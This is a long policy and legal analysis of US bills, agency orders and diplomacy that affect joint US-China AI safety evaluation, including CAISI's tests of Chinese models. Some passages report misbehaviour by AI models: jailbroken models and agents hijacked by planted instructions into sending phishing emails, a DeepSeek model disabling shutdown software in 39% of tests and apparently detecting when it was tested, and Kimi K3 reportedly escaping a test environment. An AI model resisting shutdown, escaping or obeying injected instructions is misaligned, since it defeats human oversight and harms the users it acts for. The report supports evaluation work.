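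The Washington think tank CNAS published a reply in August (CNAS 2026) that comes closest to an evaluator's view. CNAS takes the threat from Chinese models seriously and wants direct action against the companies that make them. But it rejects both banning the models and ignoring their risks, and asks for better evidence that government and industry can use to manage those risks. Producing this evidence requires testing the models, and evaluators may avoid doing so if they expect a letter from Congress for having "evaluated" a Chinese model.

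## The No Adversarial AI Act and the bill to end AI research with China

Moolenaar had already proposed banning Chinese models from federal systems before the November report did, in the No Adversarial AI Act, a bill he introduced in June 2025. In January 2025, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, had introduced a bill that would make nearly all AI research with Chinese organisations an offence. Neither bill had become law by December 2026. Moolenaar's bill would apply only to federal agencies and would let them keep testing Chinese models. Hawley's would outlaw a joint evaluation for almost any American, even if both sides published everything they used.

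### What the No Adversarial AI Act would require

Moolenaar's House text of the *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) has the same terms as the Senate bill from Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, which also starts the process for issuing FASCSA orders, would have 60 days after enactment to list all AI "produced or developed by a foreign adversary". "Foreign adversary" currently covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Akin's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce No Adversarial AI Act* (2025). OMB, the White House budget office, would have 180 days to publish the list, and the council would have to update it at least every 180 days.

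Within 90 days of enactment, and without waiting for the list to be published, each agency head would have to "review and consider for exclusion and removal" any listed AI provided by a "foreign adversary entity". This could be a company based in one of the four countries, a company in which owners from those countries hold at least 20 per cent, or anyone under their direction or control. The Treasury's ownership rule for sanctions uses a 50 per cent threshold, so the bill could cover a Singapore start-up that has one large Chinese investor but is not subject to sanctions.

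That section's heading describes it as a prohibition, and press coverage such as Jamison's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks to Ban Government Use of Foreign Adversary AI Tools* (2025) described the bill as a ban. The operative words are weaker, so an agency that reviewed Alibaba's Qwen, considered removing it and decided to keep it could argue that it had complied. But the bill also lets agencies approve exceptions, which they would hardly need if considering removal were enough. The sponsors probably intended a ban, but the wording falls short of one.

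An AI can come off the list only if its owner certifies, with evidence, that no foreign adversary produced or developed it, and the council agrees. Proof of safety would not help, so Alibaba couldn't get Qwen removed by showing the council that an independent evaluator had found no problems with it.

Alibaba might have a better argument based on the bill's wording. The bill defines a "foreign adversary" as a country and defines the companies in that country separately, but the list covers only AI made by a foreign adversary. Alibaba could certify that a private company, not a foreign adversary, developed Qwen. The council would almost certainly reject this, given the bill's purpose, but Congress could fix the problem by adding a few words.

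The No Adversarial AI Act also leaves unclear how to treat models that Americans build from Chinese weights. For example, the council might list Cursor's Composer 2 because Moonshot AI developed the model it is built on. But agencies only have to review AI that a foreign adversary entity *provides*, and Cursor's owner is American.

### The exception for government testers

An agency head could approve an exception if acquiring or using the AI is "necessary" for one of four purposes: "evaluation, training, testing, or analysis"; scientifically valid research; counterterrorism or counterintelligence work; or functions critical to the agency's mission. The agency head would have to notify OMB and two congressional committees in writing but would not need their approval.

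For CAISI, the secretary of commerce would decide whether to approve an exception, because the bill uses an existing definition of "executive agency" that refers to whole departments. The bill sets no deadline for approving an exception and does not limit one to a single model, so one exception could presumably cover all of CAISI's tests of Chinese models.

This exception is more permissive than the Department of Homeland Security's order against DeepSeek, under which CAISI has to ask another agency for permission and apparently had only 60 days to do so. But the bill would not replace that order. Its exception applies only to decisions made under the bill, so CAISI would still need separate permission to run a DeepSeek model.

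### Hawley's ban on research with China

Senator Hawley introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* on 29 January 2025, days after DeepSeek's app became popular in the United States. According to his office's press release, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, the bill would ban trade in AI technology with China, AI research by American companies in China or with Chinese companies, and American investment in Chinese AI.

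The research ban would bind American universities, research institutions, citizens and permanent residents as well as companies. None of them could intentionally do AI research or development in China. Nor could they do it for, on behalf of or in collaboration with an "entity of concern", or with a Chinese national who works for one.

Every university, research institution and company organised under Chinese law is an entity of concern, and so are the Chinese government and its affiliates. The US government therefore wouldn't need to list them individually. China includes Hong Kong and Macau, so the law would treat the University of Hong Kong in the same way as Zhipu AI.

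Americans also could not intentionally transfer "information relating to research" on AI directly to or from China or an entity of concern. The information would not have to be secret, technical or useful.

The bill defines research as "systematic study directed toward fuller scientific knowledge or understanding", which describes an AI evaluation well. Its definition of AI includes any software that uses computation to "make or aid decisions", which might cover an ordinary spreadsheet. The trade ban covers any technology or intellectual property that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities. Because intellectual property includes every copyrighted work, a literal reading would bar an American publisher from selling a statistics textbook in Beijing.

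| Ban in Hawley's bill | Start | Main penalties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Importing or exporting AI technology and intellectual property | 180 days after enactment | Those of the export-control statute, with prison for wilful violations |
| Joint AI research and transfers of research information | On enactment | Fines of up to $100 million for an organisation and $1 million for a person, and loss of federal grants, contracts and licences |
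| Investing in or lending to Chinese AI developers with military, surveillance or human-rights links | One year after enactment | Those of the main sanctions statute |

Anyone who broke the research ban would also be ineligible for federal grants and loans for five years. The government could sue them for three times its losses and a civil fine, which could reach $100 million for an organisation. The bill would add the offence to immigration law's list of aggravated felonies, so a researcher with a green card could face deportation.

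The drafting is rough. One cross-reference points to the wrong section, and the investment ban relies on a term, "Chinese entity of concern", that the bill never quite defines. A committee would probably rewrite much of the bill before voting on it, so these readings are a better guide to what Hawley proposed than to what Congress might pass.

### One joint test under both bills

Suppose the California non-profit and the unlisted Shanghai institute from the export-control example run a simpler test. They download publicly available Qwen weights and use a public benchmark to measure how reliably the model refuses dangerous requests. They plan to publish all the code and scores. A professor at an American university helps analyse the results, and CAISI wants to repeat the test on its own servers.

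None of the participants needs an export licence for this under current rules. The professor still has to check the terms of any grant.

| Step | No Adversarial AI Act | Hawley's bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The non-profit downloads the weights | Legal | Illegal if a download from China counts as an import |
| The non-profit tests a copy already in the United States, alone | Legal | Legal |
| CAISI tests such a copy, alone | Legal with an exception | Legal |
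| The non-profit runs the test with the institute | Legal | Illegal |
| The professor analyses the results with the institute | Legal | Illegal |
| The non-profit emails the institute a paper it has already published | Legal | Illegal on a literal reading |

The No Adversarial AI Act would place new duties on CAISI but none on the non-profit or the professor, though an agency could still pass restrictions on to a contractor through its purchasing terms. The Act would not regulate whom CAISI works with, so if the secretary of commerce approved an exception for testing Qwen, CAISI could compare its scores with the Shanghai institute's.

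Under Hawley's bill, the non-profit and the professor would both break the research ban by working with the institute, even if they met its staff in California and never sent a file to China. The institute's staff would not break that ban, because it applies only to US persons. A British evaluator could take the Americans' place unless an American controlled it. But if it forwarded American code to Shanghai, it could breach the separate ban on reexports.

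Nationality alone would not make research illegal. The professor could still study Qwen with a Chinese doctoral student who worked only for the American university, but the work could be illegal if the student also held a post at a Chinese institute.

It is less certain whether the bill would ban downloading model weights from China, because it does not define "importation". Customs law mostly concerns physical goods, but Hawley's ban expressly covers software and cloud services, so a court might well decide that downloading weights from a Chinese server is an import. This question would not arise for weights already in the United States, so Americans could keep testing the Qwen models they had while the rest of the world moved to newer ones.

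**Published material** would not be exempt under Hawley's bill. The EAR exclude it through a Commerce Department regulation, and the Berman Amendment restricts the president's powers under the sanctions statute, so neither stops Congress from passing a new ban. The bill directs the Commerce Department to write regulations for the trade ban, and the department might try to exempt published material in them. The attorney general would write the rules for the research ban, but the bill calls for rules that enforce the ban, which leaves little room to exempt conduct the text plainly covers.

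Posting a paper on an open website is probably legal if only Americans did the work, because the author has not sent it "directly" to China, even if a Chinese reader downloads it. Emailing the same paper to a colleague in Shanghai is harder to defend.

### Dependence and espionage

Moolenaar presented his bill as part of a "new Cold War" with AI at its centre, according to Baksh and Friedman's *House China panel proposes ban on federal agencies using artificial intelligence tech* (2025). The main arguments for keeping Chinese AI out of government are the risk of dependence, as with the Huawei equipment that was costly to remove, and the risk of espionage, as with DeepSeek's hosted service.

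Both worries matter much less for a test of public weights on an isolated machine. The bill's exception for testing allows for this, so the bill suits evaluation fairly well.

The exception still depends on an official being willing to use it. The text makes approval easy, but it may be politically difficult, because a secretary of commerce who approves an exception has to tell two congressional committees in writing that the department needs Chinese AI.

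Hawley's case against Americans writing public benchmarks with Chinese researchers is about the transfer of skills. Concerns about dependence or espionage don't explain a ban on that work. His office's press release called for "cutting China off from American ingenuity", and the research ban follows from the idea that Americans teach a rival whenever they work with it.

### Does evaluation know-how help a rival?

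The most obvious way a shared cyber evaluation can improve a model's abilities is through training. In reinforcement learning, a developer gives a model many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and the training makes successful behaviour more likely. A good cyber evaluation also consists of realistic tasks and a program that scores them. A partner such as Shanghai AI Laboratory, which trains its own models, could use an American test to make a model better at the skill the test was supposed to monitor.

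Evaluators also learn how to get a model to perform at its best. To avoid underestimating a dangerous ability, they give the model tools, let it check its own work, or run it many times and keep the best attempt. A developer can use the same methods to make a product more capable.

Hawley's worry has some merit even when the results are public, because partners also learn things the paper doesn't include, such as which designs failed and why a promising score turned out to be a mistake.

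It has much less force when the files are public too. In the Qwen example, the institute already has the weights, the benchmark was online before the project began, and the code will be public soon. A ban would deny the institute only the conversations. Americans would also learn from those conversations, since Chinese evaluators are skilled themselves.

What is being tested probably matters more than the partner's nationality. A private set of hacking tasks with automatic scoring could directly help a developer build a better hacking model. A study of whether safeguards survive further training would mostly help a developer make those safeguards harder to remove. Americans have reason to want Chinese developers to do this, because anyone, including criminals, can download the weights they release.

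Methods of searching for hidden triggers could help an honest developer find tampering in its own supply chain, but they could also help a dishonest developer avoid detection. An evaluator could therefore reasonably share old methods and keep the best current ones private.

A law aimed at this problem would restrict particular tests and techniques. Export rules already restrict the most sensitive technical material, but a scored set of ordinary coding tasks can usually go to an unlisted institute without a licence. Hawley's bill would ban such transfers, but it would also ban work on safeguards and public benchmarks. The No Adversarial AI Act would not affect these transfers, since it concerns the government's own systems.

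### Speech, insight and open science

Hawley's bill would probably face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office before they could receive "communist political propaganda" from abroad. That decision would help an evaluator who wanted to read a Shanghai laboratory's paper or send the laboratory a published one.

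The government would have a stronger defence for restricting joint work. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to designated foreign terrorist organisations, even for peaceful purposes. The Court distinguished between independent speech and work done in coordination with a designated group. But a court could accept that ruling and still find Hawley's ban far too broad, because it would apply to every university in China rather than to specific organisations that the government had designated.

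The No Adversarial AI Act raises few free-speech concerns, because the government can generally decide what software its own offices run, and federal employees could still use Qwen at home. The judge in the Texas TikTok case relied partly on the same point. Hawley's research ban, by contrast, would also apply to what an evaluator does at home.

The most practical objection, particularly to the import ban, is **loss of insight** into Chinese models. Chinese developers would still release new weights and attackers would still use them, but Americans could not obtain them. American defenders would have to rely on foreign evaluators to learn what the models could do, and might not be allowed to check the results. The ban would also make it harder to find evidence for Hawley's concerns about Chinese AI.

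The harm to open science would go beyond the projects that the bill bans. An organisation found in violation would lose its federal grants, including those for work unrelated to AI. A university would probably respond by restricting far more than the law required. It might tell staff not to answer questions from Chinese researchers about their own published work.

### The two bills in December 2026

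Both versions of the No Adversarial AI Act were still in committee in June 2026. PolicySoup's *No Adversarial AI Act* listed the House version with the Oversight Committee, and PolicySoup listed the Senate version with the Homeland Security Committee. Hawley's bill had gone to the Senate Judiciary Committee. By July 2026 it had no co-sponsors, and Congress had taken no action on it since its introduction, according to AIP's *Decoupling America’s Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act*. Neither proposal had come to a vote by July, and there is no public sign that either has advanced since. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

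A stalled bill can still become law as part of the annual defence act, which Congress nearly always passes. In 2025 Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee, proposed an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8* that would have added the No Adversarial AI Act to the defence act for fiscal 2026. Congress instead enacted the narrower limits on defence and intelligence systems.

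The defence act for fiscal 2027 is unfinished. The House passed its version by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July 2026, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. A week earlier, a Senate vote to begin debate had failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed. Congress was still negotiating the final text on 28 November, according to Huber's *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?* (2026).

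It is unclear whether the act will include a government-wide ban on Chinese AI. MeriTalk's account of the House version mentions a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents but no such ban. News summaries can omit short provisions, however, and the fiscal 2026 act ran to 1,259 pages, according to Kraus's *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (2026). *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) notes that the committee drafts deal with AI procurement and with adversaries' AI capabilities, and either subject could include limits on Chinese models. Negotiators can also add language that neither chamber's version contained.

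Some House members wanted the act to increase testing. An amendment from June 2026 would have the Pentagon's AI office set up a team to continuously monitor and assess adversaries' AI. Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, offered an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* that combined an assessment of the risks of adversaries' AI with diplomacy about them. Neither amendment has any effect unless the House adopts it, but both show that concern about Chinese AI can lead to more evaluation as well as to bans.

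The Senate's intelligence bill for fiscal 2027 is more restrictive. The Senate Intelligence Committee advanced it 14 to 3, and it would prohibit buying products and services made in China, according to JNS's *Senate panel advances Intelligence Authorization Act*. This would probably stop an intelligence agency from paying for a Chinese developer's online service, but not from downloading free weights that the existing DeepSeek restrictions allow.

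Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported in November that Senator Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, expected Congress to settle the defence act and defence spending at the same time. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the prospects for both as highly uncertain, because Democrats won both chambers and take over in January. The No Adversarial AI Act could survive the change of control, because it has had Democratic sponsors from the start. Hawley's bill had no co-sponsors, so it looks much less likely to return in a similar form.

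### Congress and CAISI's foreign partners

The law barely addresses whom CAISI may work with abroad. The bill that the House Science Committee advanced in June would give the centre its first statute, and Congress could use it to set terms for foreign partnerships. Congress could also set them in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released that month. Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* calls the draft the most comprehensive bipartisan AI framework so far. The main controversy over the draft has been its three-year block on state laws about developing AI models.

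Hawley's bill doesn't mention CAISI but could severely restrict its staff. Most of them are American citizens, the Chinese government is an entity of concern, and the research ban has no exception for official work. Read literally, the bill would prohibit a CAISI scientist from sending a testing method to a Chinese state laboratory, even if the president had approved the exchange. Courts might decide, however, that Congress did not mean to stop officials from carrying out the president's foreign policy.

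## US government tests of Chinese models and official talks with Beijing

CAISI tests Chinese models without Chinese partners. Between September 2025 and July 2026 it published five evaluations of them, four on its own and one with the British institute. American and Chinese officials have begun to talk about AI safety, and in November 2026 the US Treasury secretary spoke of exchanging testing practices. There is no public sign that the talks have led to a joint test. The main obstacle is policy rather than law, since the laws that restrict official scientific work with China don't name NIST.

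### The order to test Chinese models

In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump told CAISI to "conduct research and, as appropriate, publish evaluations" of leading Chinese models, checking them for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points. Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee, quoted this instruction in an August 2026 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Khanna, 2026). CAISI also has to track how widely people use foreign AI and look for foreign influence in it.

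The plan is presidential policy, so a president can change it without Congress. The order doesn't forbid CAISI from working with a Chinese institute. But another part of the plan calls for countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies, so an official who proposed a joint test would find little support in the plan.

### What the five evaluations found

| Chinese model | How the testers ran it | Compared with | Main result | Stated limits |
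| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (September 2025) | Open-weight models | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Behind the best US model on almost every benchmark | Preliminary, with known weaknesses in the measures |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) | Open-weight model, same method as for DeepSeek | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss, the three DeepSeek models | Best Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement | Censorship scores not comparable with the September ones |
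| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | Downloaded weights on cloud servers | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind | Cyber score estimated from part of the test |
| GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | Downloaded weights on cloud servers | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, V4 Pro | Similar to GPT-5.2, a model six months older | Developer's own service might give different results |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Before the planned release of the weights, route not stated | Leading US models, GLM-5.2 | Well behind in cyberattacks, but ahead of GLM-5.2 | Preliminary, with few tests |

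In the first evaluation, CAISI found the largest gap in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than DeepSeek's best. One American model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek for similar performance. This means DeepSeek cost about 54 per cent more, not 35 per cent more as MeriTalk reported.

The results for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking were more uneven. CAISI reported that it scored 40.0 on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, against 73.5 for GPT-5. On a set of advanced high school mathematics problems, it scored slightly higher than GPT-5, with 93.1 against 91.8.

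CAISI used item response theory, a method from educational testing, to calculate that V4 Pro was eight months behind. It treated models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI fits the abilities and difficulties to all the results at once.

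On NIST's published scale, a 200-point lead means roughly three times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time. V4 Pro's overall ability was close to that of GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

A single ability score hides a model's strengths and weaknesses on particular tests. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests, but on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, V4 Pro scored 46 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 63 per cent. An evaluator concerned with one particular danger should look at the separate results.

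The separate results for cyberattacks show fairly clearly that GLM-5.2 trails three US models. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome and measures how far it gets in exploiting them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports scores of 21.4 per cent for GLM-5.2, 38.1 for Opus 4.8, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 57.2 for Mythos Preview.

Two weeks later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 reached 32 per cent. The model never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The evaluators also tested it on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and completed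 the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so this doesn't show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-protected company.

GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent on ExploitBench in the joint test and 21.4 per cent in CAISI's own test. The set-ups probably differed slightly, so a gap of a few points between two reports means little.

### Safeguards and censorship

In 2025, CAISI used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's refusals, to test safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their material. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

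GLM-5.2 did much better. None of the public hijacking attacks CAISI tried on it worked, and it refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of ten tasks that required building a working exploit without an openly malicious purpose, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models.

These results are a lower limit on the danger because CAISI tested the models only through prompts and did not remove any model's safeguards.

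The Action Plan had singled out censorship. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as the American ones. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of party talking points in Chinese but only 7 per cent in English. The published evaluations of V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no censorship results. Khanna objected to the omission in August and asked Lutnick whether CAISI would test for propaganda again. The words "as appropriate" in the Action Plan give CAISI some discretion over what it publishes, so leaving the results out doesn't clearly breach the order.

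Kimi K3 appears to be the last Chinese model for which CAISI has published an evaluation. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped releasing its reports, according to the Associated Press. CAISI may still be testing Chinese models privately, though it would need an exception from the Department of Homeland Security's removal order to test DeepSeek's.

### Why CAISI tests this way

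CAISI runs Chinese models itself where it can. It downloaded the weights for GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, without querying the developers' services or any other company that hosts the models. This kept its private questions from the developers and meant that it sent nothing to Zhipu AI, which is on the Entity List.

When evaluators run a model independently, a wrong setting can make a good model look bad. To guard against this, CAISI first reproduced some of the scores the developers had reported. It also used a prompt that Zhipu AI had published for mathematics questions, without which GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower. A Chinese partner could help with such details when the developer has not published them.

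How UK AISI and CAISI got access to Kimi K3 is harder to explain. Their joint assessment came out on 23 July, four days before Moonshot AI's planned deadline for releasing the weights. They wrote only that the model's "hosting setup" had limited them to a selection of tests. If they used Moonshot AI's own service, the company's servers received their prompts, including those from private tests.

CAISI relies on private tests because developers' own results can overstate a model's abilities. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 Pro matched models about two months old. NIST's estimate was eight months, based on nine benchmarks, two of them non-public. CAISI had committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance so that it couldn't choose them based on their results. Zhipu AI placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on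 PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language.

This is good evidence that the developers' numbers were too high, though it doesn't show why. The models may have seen the public questions in training, or PortBench may measure a skill they are worse at.

In the safeguard tests, CAISI ran the American models with all of their developers' filters but ran GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro without any added filters, which could look unfair to a Chinese developer. CAISI's reason is that people who run the weights on their own machines get the models without added filters. That is reasonable for a report about downloaded weights, but the results provide little evidence about the safety of Zhipu AI's paid service, as CAISI more or less acknowledges.

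### A test presented as a contest

When CAISI published its first DeepSeek report, Lutnick called it a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that "American AI dominates". CAISI was much more careful. According to MeriTalk, the report contained a disclaimer that including models did not "assert their superiority over any other model" and that its measures had known methodological limitations.

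The contest doesn't seem to have distorted the measurements, since CAISI published results favorable to Chinese models. It reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in the world at its release, and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than earlier Chinese models.

The contest with China has more influence on which questions CAISI asks, such as how many months China is behind, how many people download Chinese models and how often those models repeat party narratives. A state-backed laboratory in Shanghai could not easily put its name to a test for Communist Party talking points. Even on a neutral subject, it would know that a US cabinet member might present the results as a Chinese defeat. On the American side, an official who approves joint work with an "adversary" may have to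 defend it before a congressional committee.

Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group with members from Tsinghua University, chose questions that would interest both sides. In October 2026 it ran 34 tests of how agents based on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 behave, including whether they evade human oversight. When warned that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. The rate fell to 2 per cent when the model was explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. Fangcun AI used DeepSeek's public interface and said it received no money or special access from the company. It also warned that the model often seemed to detect that it was being tested.

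CAISI's published evaluations of Chinese models don't include a test like this. An American group could repeat it, and the result could be interesting even if neither country came out behind.

CAISI's instability is another difficulty for a possible partner. Khanna notes that its director lost the job in April 2026 after four days, and his successor resigned in July after about three months. In October the White House planned to move three senior officials from the centre to work under Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes this to The Information, which cited an unnamed White House official. Critics fear the White House could alter or tone down the centre's findings, while others think being closer to the president could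 bring it money and attention.

### The Wolf Amendment

The move to the White House could also matter legally because of the Wolf Amendment, a condition Congress has put in annual spending laws since 2011. It bars the bodies listed in it from spending money on bilateral work with China or any Chinese-owned company, unless a later law specifically authorises the work.

Recent versions of the amendment, including the one for fiscal 2026, list NASA, OSTP and the National Space Council. They don't list NIST or the Commerce Department, so the amendment doesn't stop CAISI from running a test with a Chinese institute. Congress could change that by adding NIST in any year's spending law.

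If CAISI's officials became OSTP employees and planned a joint test, the amendment would probably apply to their work. If they stayed on NIST's payroll and only reported to Kratsios informally, it would be less clear whether the amendment applied, since OSTP could still be using its own money to plan or direct the project. An official in that position would want a written legal opinion before contacting anyone in Shanghai.

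The amendment has two gaps. It covers only bilateral work, so OSTP could join a multilateral test that included China. The named bodies can also do bilateral work if they certify, after consulting the FBI, that it won't transfer technology or data with security or economic implications to China, and won't involve officials whom the US has found to be directly involved in human rights violations. They have to notify Congress at least 30 days in advance. A test using only public weights and public questions might qualify, but an exchange of private cyber tasks would be much harder to certify.

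In 2011, OSTP spent about $3,500 on meetings with Chinese officials. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, concluded that this broke the law. The Justice Department disagreed, arguing that Congress could not use the amendment to stop the president's representatives from conducting diplomacy. No court has settled the disagreement. The Justice Department's argument would protect Kratsios at a diplomatic meeting about AI better than a technical team that ran tests for three months.

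### The science agreement and visitors to NIST

The United States and China signed an agreement on scientific cooperation in 1979. It lapsed in August 2024, and that December the two governments renewed it for five years in a narrower form. The new version covers basic research between government agencies and adds terms on researchers' safety and two-way data sharing. It excludes critical and emerging technologies, which the US government defines to include AI.

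An official joint evaluation therefore can't use the agreement's terms on data or intellectual property. CAISI's lawyers could argue that measuring a model is basic research and doesn't develop the technology. The State Department would probably reject this argument, because the American side narrowed the agreement to keep such subjects out. But the agreement doesn't prohibit anything outside its scope. The two governments could write a separate arrangement for AI testing, and universities and companies don't need the agreement.

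A Chinese evaluator who wanted to work inside CAISI would face the Commerce Department's rules on foreign visitors. NIST regularly hosts foreign guest researchers, but each one needs a staff sponsor and a security check, with a fuller check for longer stays. The sponsor must also make sure the visitor doesn't see controlled technology without a licence. Since 2023 NIST has had a research-security framework for reviewing the risks of individual foreign partnerships, including the partner's affiliations and the technology involved.

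A specialist from Shanghai AI Laboratory who asked to spend two months on cyber tests would do badly in such a review, even if the two presidents were on good terms. The department can also tighten these rules without congressional approval. A meeting in a hotel about published methods would not require access to NIST's buildings, but CAISI's staff would still need permission to hold it.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

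US and Chinese officials were already discussing AI safeguards in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he didn't think there would be talks if China were ahead, and that the administration would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into safeguards and then take them to the world, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Under this plan the US would set the terms rather than work with China as an equal. By Bessent's account, the talks also depend on an American lead, which CAISI has estimated at only a few months.

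In September, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and Beijing called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither quoted passage mentions evaluation, joint testing or CAISI.

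The incident channel could be somewhat useful to evaluators. Khanna wrote that Kimi K3 escaped from a testing environment onto the open internet in August. If an escaped Chinese model attacked a Chinese hospital from an American evaluator's server, Beijing might well take it for a deliberate American attack. Officials could use the channel to explain what had happened. But the governments have not published a definition of an incident or said who will answer. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called these "the real questions".

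Bessent's 10 November remark about exchanging best practices for testing is the closest any official has publicly come to proposing joint work. Such an exchange could mean as little as each side describing how it keeps its tests from leaking. It wouldn't require either side to share test questions or run a model for the other.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent afterwards told CNBC the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. The Chinese account promised greater cooperation on AI, and Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the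 state news agency Xinhua on the need to keep AI under human control.

None of these accounts mentions joint testing. Officials may have discussed it privately or left it to the separate dialogue, whose next session was also due by November. It is unclear whether that session took place or whether the leaders' meeting counted as one.

### No change to the rules

The talks have not changed the rules that bind American evaluators. The September announcements set up a forum and a channel but didn't amend the export rules, so an American who needed a licence to send a private answer key to Shanghai before the announcements still needs one. They also didn't remove Zhipu AI or the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence from the Entity List, or exempt safety tests from grant conditions.

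The Commerce Department tightened the rules on computing during the talks, announcing its restrictions on remote access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent saw no contradiction between competing with China and agreeing on human control. In the same interview he said that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

Even a firm agreement on joint testing would require further action by US agencies. The Bureau of Industry and Security would have to issue licences or a new rule before anyone could send controlled material. The Department of Homeland Security would have to approve an exception if the test used a DeepSeek model on CAISI's servers. NSF and the Pentagon would have to decide whether their grant holders could take part. The president can order most of these agencies to act, but he can't waive conditions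 set by law.

An agreement could still make institutions less cautious. If the president had asked the government's own testers to work with Chinese evaluators, a university would find it harder to justify refusing lawful contact with them for fear of appearing disloyal. The September announcements are too vague to have much of this effect, but a written agreement that named testing as a subject and CAISI as the body responsible would have more.

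Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, considers a grand bargain or an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future. Testing a model's public weights with public questions would not require either agreement.
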